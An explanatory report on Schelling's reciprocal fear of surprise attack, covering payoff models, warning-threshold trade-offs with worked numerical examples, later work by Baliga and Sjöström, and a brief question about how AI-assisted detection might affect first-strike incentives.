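# Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack: When Expecting a First Strike Causes One

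## Two sides who each fear the other will strike first

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack is a problem in the theory of conflict in which two sides that both prefer peace to war may still fight, because each suspects that the other might strike and whoever strikes first has an advantage. The American economist Thomas Schelling named the problem in 1958, with the nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union in mind.

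Schelling (1960) introduced the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* with the example of a burglary. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun, and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder means to shoot, and so shoot first. Or he may think that the householder expects *him* to shoot, which would give the householder a reason to fire and the burglar a reason to fire first. The same reasoning can be extended to further layers of expectation. Whichever man fires can truthfully claim that he did it to stop someone who was only trying to stop him, so "self-defence" no longer identifies the person who did not start the fight.

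The same problem can arise without guns. Schelling pointed out that two business partners face it if each could run off with the joint assets and suspects the other of thinking about it. Members of a gang under police pressure face it too, because some may kill others to keep them from informing, and the ones in danger may inform to save themselves.

The predicament needs three conditions. First, each side must do better by attacking first than by being attacked first. The size of that gap is the *first-strike advantage*, and without it a frightened side could wait and see. Second, both sides must prefer peace to any war, even one they open with a successful surprise attack. A side that preferred war would be an ordinary aggressor, and fear would hardly be needed to explain its attack. Third, neither side can be sure that the other won't attack. If both were sure, they would stay at peace.

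### Preemption, prevention and aggression

*Preemption* means attacking because one believes the other side is about to attack. The householder preempts if he fires because he sees the burglar raising his gun. *Prevention* means attacking now because one expects to be weaker later, even though one doesn't think an attack is imminent. The householder acts preventively if he shoots a burglar who is already climbing out of the window, because the man may return next week with three friends. Plain aggression doesn't require fear, as when the burglar shoots because he wants the silver.

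States that are content with things as they are can still have preventive motives. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that this is because leaders cannot bind their successors, so a neighbour who is satisfied today may want something different in ten years. (The *security dilemma* is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe.) He quoted the British foreign secretary Sir Edward Grey, who told King Edward VII that if the German fleet ever became superior to the British one, the German army could conquer Britain. If Britain had acted on that thought by sinking the German fleet in harbour while it was still the smaller, this would have been prevention, whereas sinking it because it was preparing to attack would have been preemption.

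The distinction is harder to apply to a real government than to state, because a government may hold both motives at once and has good reason to call its attack preemptive whether or not it was. Both problems will matter in the historical cases.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its basic tool for two players is a payoff table, which lists what each player gets for every combination of choices. Schelling used the numbers below, with A's payoff first in each cell and B's second.

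| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. If both attack at once, neither has the benefit of surprise and each gets 0. Only the comparisons between the numbers matter.

If A expects B to wait, A gets 1 by waiting and 0.5 by attacking, so A waits. If A expects B to attack, A gets −0.5 by waiting and 0 by attacking, so A attacks. The same holds for B. Game theorists call a pair of choices an *equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. This table has two equilibria, one in which both sides wait and one in which both attack. Both sides prefer the first, and the only reason either has to attack is the thought that the other might.

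If A thinks B will attack with probability *p*, waiting is worth 1 × (1 − *p*) − 0.5 × *p* to A on average, and attacking is worth 0.5 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one half. At *p* = 0.3, waiting is worth 0.55 and attacking 0.35, so a mildly suspicious A still waits. At *p* = 0.7, the figures are −0.05 and 0.15, so A attacks. If surprise is more effective, giving the attacker 0.9 and the victim −0.9, the break-even point falls to one in ten. Both sides still prefer peace to war, but a suspicion that was too weak to justify attacking before can now make it the better choice.

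This is the structure of the *stag hunt*, a story that goes back to Rousseau. A party of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, and then all eat well. If one man runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Jervis ranked the outcomes for each hunter from best to worst: everyone cooperates, he alone chases a rabbit, everyone chases rabbits, and he stays at his post while someone else defects. Schelling's four payoffs (1, 0.5, 0, −0.5) follow the same order. Jervis also listed reasons a hunter might doubt his companions even though they all want the stag: another man may not understand the situation, may be unable to resist a rabbit, or may himself distrust a third. Voicing such doubts makes things worse, because it makes a man look as if he is about to defect.

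The *prisoner's dilemma* differs by one swap in the ranking. The police separately question two prisoners who committed a crime together, and each can accuse the other of a more serious one. A prisoner who accuses his partner without being accused goes free, so each does better by accusing a silent partner than by staying silent too. Accusing is also the better choice if the partner accuses. Both therefore accuse, and both do worse than if they had kept quiet. In Jervis's terms, there is an offensive incentive to defect as well as a defensive one.

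The reciprocal fear of surprise attack starts as a stag hunt. Commentators have often summarised Schelling's paper as a study of the prisoner's dilemma, but that is not right for the table above. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a successful surprise is worth more than peace. If 1.2 replaces 0.5 and −1.2 replaces −0.5, attacking is better whatever the other side does. Schelling noted that both players then end with 0 when they could have had 1. But this change also breaks the second of the three conditions, since both sides would now prefer a war they could win by surprise to peace.

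The game can also become a prisoner's dilemma without any change in how much either side likes war, which is the more interesting case. In the first of his models, Schelling gave each side a *basic chance of attack*, the probability that it attacks for reasons other than fear, such as greed, irrationality or accident. If that chance is high enough on both sides, waiting no longer reliably keeps the peace, and the payoff table that accounts for this is a prisoner's dilemma.

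In a stag hunt, a side that is convinced the other will wait wants to wait too, so reassurance works, but in a prisoner's dilemma that side still does better by defecting. Jervis observed that players who expect to meet again indefinitely can escape the dilemma, since each has something to lose from the other's later defection, but this helps little when the first defection may disarm the other player for good. A government also may not know which of the two games it is playing. Acharya and Ramsay modeled this uncertainty by giving each country a slightly unreliable signal of how much it would gain by defecting alone.

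### Two gunmen, and two sides who can both shoot back

If the first-strike advantage turns suspicion into attack, the natural remedy is to remove it. Schelling illustrated this with the gunfight of the Old West. The revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so survival depended on who drew first, and knowing this made each man readier to draw. If each gunman could count on living long enough after a hit to fire back with his aim unimpaired, neither would gain by drawing early, and so neither would have much reason to fear that the other would.

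A *second-strike force*, meaning weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, is the nuclear equivalent of the dying gunman's good aim. Such forces are supposed to produce *crisis stability*, in which neither side gains by striking first even when it thinks war is likely. Schelling insisted that this is different from numerical balance. Two countries can be perfectly balanced and still be in the gunmen's position if only the one that strikes first can obliterate the other. In the payoff table, second-strike forces on both sides shrink the gap between attacking first and being attacked first. If the gap closes altogether, so that every kind of war is worth the same, attacking is never the better choice, however much each side suspects the other.

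Schelling drew some odd conclusions from this. Two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as two thousand of which only a tenth would survive. Missiles give their owner a reason to strike first if they are accurate enough to destroy other missiles, but not if they can hit only cities. A country should perhaps even be glad if its enemy's submarines are impossible to find, because an enemy who feels safe has less reason to shoot early.

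Schelling also worked out a case in which more weapons are better than fewer. A country needs 100 surviving missiles to threaten adequate retaliation, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the country starts with 200, the attacker must destroy just over half, which takes slightly more than 200 missiles. If it starts with 400, the attacker must destroy three quarters and needs more than 800. If it starts with 800, the attacker needs over 2,400. The required ratio rises from about one to one, to two to one, to three to one, so cheating on an agreement becomes harder as the permitted numbers rise. Schelling called this a greatly simplified picture. It assumes that one missile destroys at most one other, which does not hold for the later missiles that carried several warheads and could each threaten several targets.

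A second-strike force also gives a state time to respond. Jervis argued that two vulnerable players must in effect choose simultaneously, while a player who can survive the other's defection can let him move first. Such a state need not act on the first ambiguous sign of menace. Schelling likewise argued that a side whose weapons will still be there in an hour has less need to react at once to a warning that may be mistaken. But Jervis added that if only one state is invulnerable, and it became so by being stronger than all the others, it can safely exploit its neighbours, who will arm accordingly.

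Governments have not always wanted as much stability as this reasoning recommends. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes a memo that Schelling sent to President Kennedy in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. The United States had promised to defend West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany, where Soviet-bloc armies far outnumbered Western ones. Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons should aim mainly to raise the risk Soviet leaders perceived, and only secondarily to destroy targets. Although he is the person most closely associated with crisis stability, this advice was close to the opposite of it. The essay explains that a secure stalemate protects the homeland but makes threats on behalf of a distant ally harder to believe, which seems right to me.

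### From Thucydides to RAND

The idea that fear causes wars is old. Thucydides traced the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused in Sparta. In this report's terms, that is mostly prevention, because the Spartans feared Athens's future power more than an imminent attack. Thomas Hobbes came closer to describing reciprocal fear in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that where no ruler keeps order, even people of modest ambitions have reason to attack first, because they cannot trust others to leave them alone. His solution was a sovereign who punishes violence, but no such sovereign rules over states.

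By the late 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, had been warning that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. In November 1957, newspapers reported that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled those bombers, had put a third of its force on alert. The following April, the Soviet government publicly protested American bomber flights. An alert that protects the bombers looks much like preparation for an attack when seen from Moscow.

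Schelling's RAND paper is dated that same April. He had trained as a Keynesian economist, and in Keynesian economics the "multiplier" is the process by which an extra dollar of spending becomes someone's income, part of which that person then spends, so that total income rises by more than a dollar. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear could work in a similar way, with a small initial probability of attack growing as each side responded to the other's fear. We can call the resulting increase over the basic chance of attack the *fear multiplier*. Such an effect is easy to believe in when people are nervous, but Schelling's harder question was whether it could also arise between two rational players who understood their predicament. He reached different answers with his two models.

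### The question about AI

An *AI-assisted defender* is a person, organisation or state that relies on AI systems to detect attacks or respond to them. Would two such defenders facing each other be more likely to start a fight that neither wants?

Better detection might partly substitute for a second-strike force, since a side that sees an attack in time loses less to surprise and can more safely wait for confirmation. But faster detection may also tempt a defender to lower its *warning threshold*, the amount of evidence it requires before responding with force. A defender with a very low threshold is on a *hair-trigger*. This reduces the risk of a *missed attack* but raises the risk of a *false alarm*, in which the defender responds to an attack that is not happening. An opponent who knows about this higher risk has a new reason to strike first.

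Several kinds of evidence are relevant, and each has a weakness. Formal models can show when fear compounds, given assumptions about how the two sides decide, but real governments may decide differently. The crisis of July 1914 and other wars involve real governments, but historians still dispute their motives. Counts of wars give some idea of how often preemption happens. Laboratory games let researchers vary one condition at a time, but the players are strangers and the stakes are tiny compared with those of a war. The record of nuclear warning systems includes alarms that people actually had to judge. War games, some with language models making the decisions, come closest to the question about AI, but no lives are at stake in them. Most of this evidence concerns people who decided without AI systems, so we also have to judge how much of it applies when AI systems are involved.

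## Schelling's models of surprise attack and imperfect warning

Schelling wanted to see whether fear could compound between two people who stay calm and calculate. He first gave each layer of suspicion its own probability: the chance that the burglar simply wants to shoot, the chance that he believes the householder wants to, the chance that he believes the householder suspects him of wanting to, and so on. Every layer adds to the total risk, but no layer determines the next. Someone has to guess each probability separately and stop at an arbitrary point, so the total includes only the suspicions he put in. A useful model would start from a few numbers and generate the other expectations from them.

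### When each side knows how dangerous the other is

Schelling therefore started with each side's basic chance of attacking for reasons other than fear, *P*, and assumed that both sides know both values. Peace is still worth 1 to each side and a joint attack 0, but a successful surprise attack is now worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim.

A side that decides to wait may now attack anyway, so the payoffs change. With *h* = 0.5 and a basic chance of 0.2 on both sides, the chance that neither attacks when both decide to wait is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Each side also has a 0.16 chance of attacking alone and a 0.16 chance of suffering such an attack, and the gain and the loss cancel. Mutual waiting is therefore worth 0.64. If one side decides to attack while the other decides to wait, the attacker achieves surprise four times in five, so on average it gets 0.4 and the victim gets −0.4.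 The same steps with a basic chance of 0.8 give the lower row.

| Basic chance on both sides | Both decide to wait | One decides to attack, the other to wait | Both decide to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 each | 0.4 for the attacker, −0.4 for the victim | 0 each |
| 0.8 | 0.04 each | 0.1 for the attacker, −0.1 for the victim | 0 each |

With basic chances of 0.2, a side that expects the other to wait gets 0.64 by waiting and 0.4 by attacking, so the game is still a stag hunt. When the chances are 0.8, it gets 0.04 by waiting and 0.1 by attacking. Attacking is also better if the other side attacks (0 rather than −0.1), so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

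The dividing line between the two games is easy to find. Consider a side that really does hold back, facing an opponent who has decided to wait but attacks anyway with probability *P*. Holding back is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* on average. Attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, which is the same as *h* − *Ph*. The *Ph* terms cancel, and holding back is better as long as

*P* < 1 − *h*.

*P* in this condition is the opponent's probability of attacking, and its limits are the break-even points found earlier, one half when *h* = 0.5 and one in ten when *h* = 0.9. Schelling also expressed the rule as odds. The odds that the opponent attacks must be lower than the loss from attacking needlessly (1 − *h*) divided by the loss from waiting when one should have attacked (*h*).

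The outcome changes abruptly at the limit. With *h* = 0.5 and basic chances of 0.49, both sides decide to wait. There is still about a 74% chance that at least one of them attacks, but all of it comes from madness and accident. With basic chances of 0.51, both sides attack for certain. Fear never raises the chance of attack gradually, say from 0.49 to 0.6. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, a history of how the idea of nuclear stability arose, reported that this result disappointed Schelling, who had wanted to see the two probabilities drive each other upwards but got only a pair of yes-or-no decisions.

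The smaller of the two basic chances often makes no difference. Suppose a volatile side has a basic chance of 0.8 and a calm side 0.2. If the volatile side waits, the calm side gets −0.14 by waiting and 0.1 by attacking, so it attacks. The volatile side would prefer to wait if the calm side did (0.46 against 0.4), but it can see that the calm side won't, so it attacks too. The result would be the same if the calm side's basic chance were zero. Being known as volatile therefore hurts the volatile side. If the calm side's basic chance stays at 0.2, the volatile side still gets about 0.55 and the calm side 0.25 as the volatile side's chance rises towards one half. Just past one half, both get 0.

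The layers of "he thinks I think" add nothing. If the burglar and the householder each have a basic chance of shooting that is too low to make the other shoot, both men can see this. The householder has no reason to shoot in self-defence, so the burglar needn't fear that he will, and the householder needn't fear that the burglar fears it. If either man's basic chance is high enough to make the other shoot, that alone is enough to start the shooting.

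Schelling checked this with a version in which the two sides take turns, each turn standing for one more cycle of suspicion. Each player can work backwards from the last turn and predict everything that follows. A 5% chance of irrational attack at every turn accumulates to 51% over fourteen turns, so with *h* = 0.5, whoever moves first in a long enough game attacks at once. But dividing the same total probability among more turns doesn't change the outcome.

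There are two reasons not to take much comfort from this. First, a joint attack is still an equilibrium even in the upper row of the table. Schelling assumed that two players who can both see that mutual waiting is best for both will choose it. He admitted that this is doubtful when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise, because somebody may attack as a precaution, and he included the chance of this in *P*. That seems too convenient, because *P* was supposed to contain everything except fear. Second, governments don't know each other's basic chances, and the results of the later models that allow for this are gloomier.

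### How a calm side can become slightly more likely to attack

Nervous people become more likely to shoot as their fear grows. If fear tightens both the householder's and the burglar's trigger fingers, each man's chance of shooting depends on the other's, and the two can rise together. But this gradual response is physiological. A calculating player either prefers to shoot or doesn't, and it would be odd for a householder to conclude from a closer look at the burglar that he should shoot with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2.

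Schelling found two ways that rational decisions can resemble nervous ones. The first is through a committee vote. If members need different amounts of provocation before they vote for war, and chance decides who attends, the probability of a majority for war rises smoothly with the danger. The second is through a warning system, which he made the basis of a second model.

A warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and a side that becomes more afraid of attack will worry more about the first mistake. It can therefore rationally lower its warning threshold, which makes it slightly more likely to attack. Schelling later quoted a scene that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had described in April 1958. In it, one country sends its bombers towards another after meteors appear on its radar, and the other country's bombers are already in the air for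 a similar reason. When the two fleets meet over the Arctic, each takes the other as proof of a real attack.

The model needs three more letters, all of which stand for probabilities. *R* is the reliability of a side's warning system, the chance that it detects an incoming attack in time. *B* is the chance that a false alarm provokes the side into attacking. The two rise together, *B* = f(*R*), because a lower threshold catches more real attacks and more seagulls. *A* is now the basic chance of attack, which leaves *P* free for the total chance that a side attacks for either reason:

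*P* = *A* + *B* − *AB*.

A surprise attack now succeeds only if the victim's warning fails. If the warning works, the victim attacks too and both get 0. The attacker's expected gain from attacking a waiting opponent is therefore *h*(1 − *R*), and the victim's expected loss is the same.

Suppose two identical sides each decide how alert to be. Making its system more reliable helps a side only if the other side attacks, which has probability *P*, and the first side has not already attacked because of a false alarm, which has probability 1 − *B*. Each extra unit of reliability then saves *h*, so the expected benefit per unit is *Ph*(1 − *B*).

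The cost is more false alarms. Without a false alarm, the side would have waited, which is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*(1 − *R*). With one it attacks, which is worth (1 − *P*)*h*(1 − *R*). The difference is 1 − *P* − *h*(1 − *R*). An extra unit of reliability adds f′ to the chance of a false alarm, where f′ is the slope of the curve, so the cost per unit is f′ multiplied by that difference. The side should keep lowering its threshold until benefit and cost are equal:

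f′ = *Ph*(1 − *B*) / (1 − *P* − *h*(1 − *R*)).

This is Schelling's condition, simplified for identical sides. A side's own basic chance of attack drops out of its calculation, because its warning system makes no difference if it is going to attack for some other reason. *P* still includes the opponent's basic chance of attack and its chance of a false alarm, so one side's precautions against attack increase the danger to the other.

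### What the multiplier looks like in numbers

Schelling gave no numerical example of the warning model, so the figures below are this report's own. Let *h* = 0.9, which makes surprise very valuable, and let *B* = 0.2*R*². A side that chooses to catch every attack then has a 20% chance of launching a mistaken one, compared with 5% for a side that chooses to catch only half.

With a basic chance of *A* = 0.02, the condition gives a reliability *R* of about 0.24, *B* of about 0.012 and *P* of about 0.032. Both sides set their warning systems to miss about three attacks in four, because a false alarm means war and a real attack is unlikely. Even so, each is 1.6 times as likely to attack as its basic chance alone would make it. If the basic chance doubles to 0.04, *R* rises to about 0.40 and *P* more than doubles, to about 0.070. If neither side had changed its threshold, *P* would have risen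 only to 0.051.

That is a fear multiplier, but it isn't much of a spiral. If each side repeatedly adjusts to the other's latest setting, the first adjustment raises *P* from 0.051 to 0.072, and later ones lower it slightly, to 0.070. Schelling noticed that a more alert opponent is more dangerous, which is a reason to lower one's own threshold. But it is also harder to surprise, so a mistaken attack on it would go worse, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Here the two effects nearly cancel, so later adjustments change *P* very little.

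A different curve, the straight line *B* = 0.2*R*, has the same worst case but produces the process Schelling was looking for. Suppose both sides start with their warning systems switched off, so that each attacks with probability *P* = 0.02. Each then chooses its best threshold against such an opponent, and *P* rises to 0.074. Each now faces a more dangerous opponent and lowers its threshold again. As this repeats, *P* rises to 0.134, then 0.169, then 0.188, and settles at about 0.21. The basic chance of attack stays at 2% throughout, and in every round both sides make the best reply to what they can see.

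Such a process settles only if the product of the two sides' reactions is less than 1. If each side answers an extra percentage point of danger with half a point of its own, the successive reactions shrink and soon die out, but they grow if each answers with more than a point. The multiplier is 1 divided by (1 minus the product), so it is 1.33 when both reactions are one half and about 5.3 when both are nine tenths. Wilson showed that Schelling had used the same test on models of national income in the 1940s. He argued that the idea of a "stable" nuclear balance came from that work, and that strategists applied it to second-strike forces only later in 1958.

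A balance that is stable in this sense can still be dangerous. Wilson drew the curves for one arbitrary set of numbers: a basic chance of attack of zero, *h* = 0.4, and a false-alarm chance that rises from 0.4 to 0.7. With these numbers, the two sides reach equilibrium when each has about a 0.68 chance of attacking. The equilibrium is stable because small disturbances die away, but it leaves each side more likely than not to attack by mistake.

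Wilson also pointed out that the model assumes each side treats the other's threshold as fixed, even though it sees that threshold move every time it looks. Economists knew this assumption from a nineteenth-century model of two competing producers, and William Fellner, one of Schelling's teachers, had criticised it in 1949. Wilson's objection is a good one against the account of the two sides adjusting in rounds, but weaker against the thresholds they end up at. Schelling also considered a version in which each side knows how the other's warning system works but must choose its own threshold without knowing the other's. That game has an equilibrium at the same thresholds, and two sides who reason their way to it don't need to watch each other.

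### Better detectors

The table shows how the risk changes when both sides get better warning systems and then choose new thresholds. *A* stays at 0.02 and *h* at 0.9, but the systems produce fewer false alarms at every level of reliability. The figures are again this report's own calculations.

| False alarms if a side catches every attack | Reliability chosen, squared curve | *P*, squared curve | *P*, straight line |
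|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.032 | 0.209 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.034 | 0.118 |
| 2% | 0.91 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

On the squared curve, a detector that is ten times better makes both sides slightly *more* likely to attack. It produces fewer false alarms at any given threshold, but the sides change their thresholds. Because a given gain in reliability now adds fewer false alarms, they raise reliability from 0.24 to 0.91 and end up with more false alarms than they started with. Once reliability reaches 1, any further improvement in the detector only reduces false alarms, which is why the last detector is so much safer. The risk peaks when a detector set to catch every attack has a false-alarm chance of about 1.7%. It doesn't fall back to its original level until that chance is about 1.2%, when the detector is about seventeen times better than the first.

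Very bad detectors are fairly safe too. If *B* = *R*², so that a side which catches every attack is also certain to launch a mistaken one, neither side relies much on its system and *P* is only about 0.026. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) asks whether we should wish for warning systems so good that false alarms are virtually impossible, or so poor that nobody is tempted to rely on them. On the squared curve, either would be better than something in between.

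With the straight line, by contrast, every improvement in the table lowers the risk by a lot. The two sides were already choosing a reliability of about 0.97 with the worst detector, so they could hardly become more vigilant. The effect of a better detector therefore depends on whether fear of false alarms is currently holding the sides back. If it is, they may respond to the improvement by becoming more vigilant, which they can't do if they are already as alert as possible.

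The squared curve is probably more realistic, because the most obvious attacks should be easy to tell from seagulls, while catching the last few ambiguous ones means accepting many false alarms. But nobody has measured such a curve for a nuclear power, and the increase in the table is less than half a percentage point. The example shows that better warning can raise the risk when both sides behave sensibly, but it gives no reason to think that better warning usually does.

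Schelling cautioned that improvements in warning are not always stabilising, but he was describing a different case. He thought the destabilising improvements were those that increase the number of extra false alarms a side must accept to catch a few more attacks. On the squared curve, each new detector reduces that number, and this reduction is what raises the risk.

The model also assumes that a side attacks if it believes the alarm. Schelling considered using the warning to "get ready" instead, for example by putting bombers in the air, where an attack on their bases can't destroy them. A false alarm would then waste fuel rather than start a war. But he noted that crews tire and aircraft have to land. An enemy who saw that the bombers were ready might wait, and the side on alert might then feel it had to attack before its readiness ran out. He proposed choosing a form of alert that can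 last, even if it is less effective at its peak, and using the extra days for emergency negotiations.

### Remedies for a danger that neither side can see

Two identical sides would like to escape from this equilibrium. One side loses whatever the other gains by surprise, so the situation is worth (1 − *P*)² to each, which is the chance that neither attacks. That value is highest when neither has any false alarms. Schelling concluded that, if the two must have identical systems, the best agreement they can make is to have no warning at all. In the example, this would bring *P* back to 0.02.

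The bargain has limits. If *h* is greater than 1, a side without warning is too tempting a target, so making surprise unreliable requires accepting some risk of false alarm. If the two sides have different basic chances of attack, the less dangerous one may reasonably want both sides to keep some warning, and might have to be compensated for giving it up.

A more practical obstacle is that neither side can check whether the other is keeping the agreement. Inspectors can count radar stations, but a warning threshold is mostly a rule about how long a government will wait to be sure and what risks it will accept in an emergency. Schelling noted that a complete absence of warning equipment might be visible, but a promise to react more slowly is not. If one side breaks the promise, the other has no recourse, because it may not discover the breach until war begins. Negotiating could also be embarrassing,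 since each government might have to admit that its own basic chance of attacking is above zero.

So he looked for remedies that change the incentives and that the other side can observe. One is for a side to blunt its own capacity for surprise. In the earlier model with known basic chances and *h* = 0.5, suppose the volatile side's basic chance is 0.6 and the calm side's is 0.2. The calm side gets 0.12 if both decide to wait and 0.2 if it attacks a waiting opponent, so it attacks, the volatile side does the same, and both get 0. If the calm side can't achieve surprise, attacking a waiting opponent is worth 0 to it, while waiting is worth 0.08. It then decides to wait, and the volatile side can see this and decides to wait too. The calm side has gained 0.08 by giving up an option. This works only within a certain range. If the volatile side's basic chance were 0.8, the calm side would attack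 anyway.

Reducing the first-strike advantage also works in the warning model, and its success there depends much less on the shape of the curve. With the worst detector in the table, halving *h* from 0.9 to 0.45 lowers *P* from 0.032 to 0.0203 on the squared curve, which removes nearly all the risk due to fear. On the straight line, *P* falls from 0.21 to 0.02 because neither side now finds a warning system worth its false alarms. Halving the false alarms instead would raise the risk slightly on the squared curve and lower it only to 0.118 on the straight line. For someone who doesn't know which curve is right, this is a good argument for reducing the advantage of surprise before improving the detectors.

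Another remedy is to pay for the enemy's warning system. Schelling returned to his distrustful business partners, who keep two separate padlocks on the vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they can't do business. Likewise, the richer country might prefer financing its opponent's radar to facing a frightened opponent prone to false alarms.

A side that gives its opponent a better detector apparently benefits only if the detector is very good. If one side on the squared curve keeps the worst detector in the table and gives its opponent the one with a 2% false-alarm cost, the opponent makes full use of it and becomes somewhat more likely to attack by mistake (its *P* rises from 0.032 to 0.040). The giver can no longer surprise its opponent, so it has more to lose from a mistaken attack and becomes much less alert, which leaves it more exposed.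 The chance that either side attacks falls very slightly, but the giver's own payoff drops from 0.938 to 0.908. If it gives away the 0.2% detector instead, its payoff rises to 0.940.

Schelling suggested that the two countries could also give each other land for observation posts, because the curve of the Earth limits radar. They could build forces that are conspicuously good at waiting out a crisis and not much good at a sudden attack. He thought each side might do this without a treaty, as long as the other understood the purpose and did the same.

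Schelling also distinguished inspection that catches the guilty from inspection that lets the innocent prove their innocence. A government that is planning an attack will hide the evidence. But if an alarm is false, both governments badly want the truth to come out and must make it believable within hours. Schelling therefore argued for having more inspectors and communication links than ordinary arms control needs, so they would already be in place in a crisis.

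Third parties make the problem harder. Schelling imagined two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building, each tempted to shoot on sight. They could hardly agree to unload their guns, because either might meet a burglar. If a watchman's payoffs are like those above with *h* = 0.9, he shoots first once he thinks that more than one in ten of the men he meets in the dark will be burglars. A malicious third party could make matters worse by firing a shot that each watchman blames on the other, a danger Schelling credited the political scientist Arthur Lee Burns with analysing. The watchmen would still gain if both became a little slower to shoot, because each, deciding alone how ready to be, ignores the danger his readiness creates for the other. But neither can tell how ready the other is until they meet.

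## Later models in which neither side knows the other's motives

Schelling's first model gave an all-or-nothing result, and he got a gradual fear multiplier only by adding faulty warning systems. The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström later found a multiplier that doesn't require a warning system. The leaders in their model differ in how much they would mind attacking, and neither knows how much the other would mind.

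Baliga and Sjöström first worked this out in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), for two governments deciding whether to buy new weapons. Their simpler version in *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011) also covers attacks. That title refers to Hobbes, who argued that modest people become aggressive because of the few who enjoy conquest.

### How a few greedy leaders frighten the others

Two leaders choose at the same moment, and only once, whether to attack or wait. Attacking costs a leader *c*, which can include money, lives, conscience and trouble at home. Striking an opponent who is waiting brings a gain of μ (the Greek letter mu), and being struck while waiting brings a loss of *d*. The loss is larger than the gain because fighting destroys things. These are one leader's payoffs:

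| | The other attacks | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | −*c* | μ − *c* |
| **Wait** | −*d* | 0 |

If *c* is below μ, the leader attacks no matter what the other does, and we can call him greedy. If *c* is above *d*, he never attacks. In between, he wants to do whatever the other leader does, as in the stag hunt. Each leader knows his own *c*, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, *c̄*.

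Let *c̄* = 1, μ = 0.05 and *d* = 0.8. One leader in twenty is greedy, so the basic chance of attack is 5%. A leader with a cost of 0.07 would rather have peace than a successful surprise. If he waits, he has a 5% chance of losing 0.8, an average loss of 0.04. If he attacks, he bears the cost of 0.07 but gains 0.05 nineteen times out of twenty, so his average loss is about 0.023, and he attacks even though he isn't greedy.

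So does everyone else with a cost below 0.0875. Each leader can work this out about the other, so the chance of attack is now at least 8.75%, which is enough to frighten leaders with costs up to about 0.116 into attacking. The prospect of their attacks frightens the next group. Each step adds three quarters as much as the one before (3.75 percentage points, then 2.8, then 2.1), and the total approaches 20%. The steps are stages in what each leader can infer about the other before either acts, rather than successive events.

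In general, a leader who expects an attack with probability *p* attacks if his cost is below μ + *p*(*d* − μ). The chance that his cost falls below that level is the level divided by *c̄*. In equilibrium this chance must equal *p* itself, which gives, for *d* below *c̄*,

*p* = μ / (*c̄* − *d* + μ).

| Loss from being struck, *d* | Chance that each side attacks | Fear multiplier | Chance that at least one attacks |
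|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 4 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 10 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 17 | 97% |
| above 1 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

The share of greedy leaders is 5% in every row. (These multipliers are larger than the ones in Wilson's test for the same strength of reaction, because that test follows a disturbance that starts on one side, while here both sides start with some greedy leaders.)

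Leaders who would never attack stop the process. At *d* = 0.8 they are a fifth of all leaders, and the chance of facing one somewhat reassures the rest. Once *d* exceeds 1, no such leaders remain. With *d* = 1.1, each step adds 5% more than the one before it, and by the fifteenth step every leader attacks. A smaller share of greedy leaders would only make the chain longer. Two leaders can therefore be certain to fight even though there is a 99.9% chance, on each side, that the leader would have preferred peace.

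This certainty depends on how the costs are distributed. The chain continues only if there are leaders slightly more reluctant than those who have already decided to attack. If 5% of leaders have a cost of 0 and all the others have a cost of 0.5, with *d* still at 1.1, the average cost is nearly the same as before. But the reluctant leaders attack only if they think an attack is more than 43% likely, and the greedy leaders alone make it only 5% likely. Mutual waiting among the reluctant is therefore an equilibrium again, though mutual attack is one too. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledged that their result needs enough uncertainty about the exact payoffs, and noted that an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, which had only a few distinct types of state, produced no such chain. Nobody knows how reluctance varies among real heads of government, so the model shows that rare greed *can* cause near-certain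 war, but not much about how often it would.

### Whether talking helps

Two frightened leaders could not get each other to stand down just by saying they are afraid. Every leader wants the other to wait, including a greedy one who plans to attack, so all of them would send whichever message sounds most reassuring, and it would carry no information.

Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this. Some leaders also want to know what the other will do so that they can do the same, and this matters most to those of moderate toughness. Before choosing, both leaders make a non-binding announcement of either "Hawk" or "Dove". In the equilibrium the paper describes, the most peaceful leaders say "Dove" and mean it, while the toughest, including all the greedy ones, say it to lull the other side. Those in between say "Hawk".

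If both say "Hawk", neither attacks, because each has revealed that he isn't greedy. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both attack. If both say "Dove", the peaceable leaders wait and the tough ones attack. Oddly, the leaders who say "Hawk" make "Dove" more believable. Fear would otherwise spread through them from the greedy to the peaceable, and by identifying themselves they interrupt that spread.

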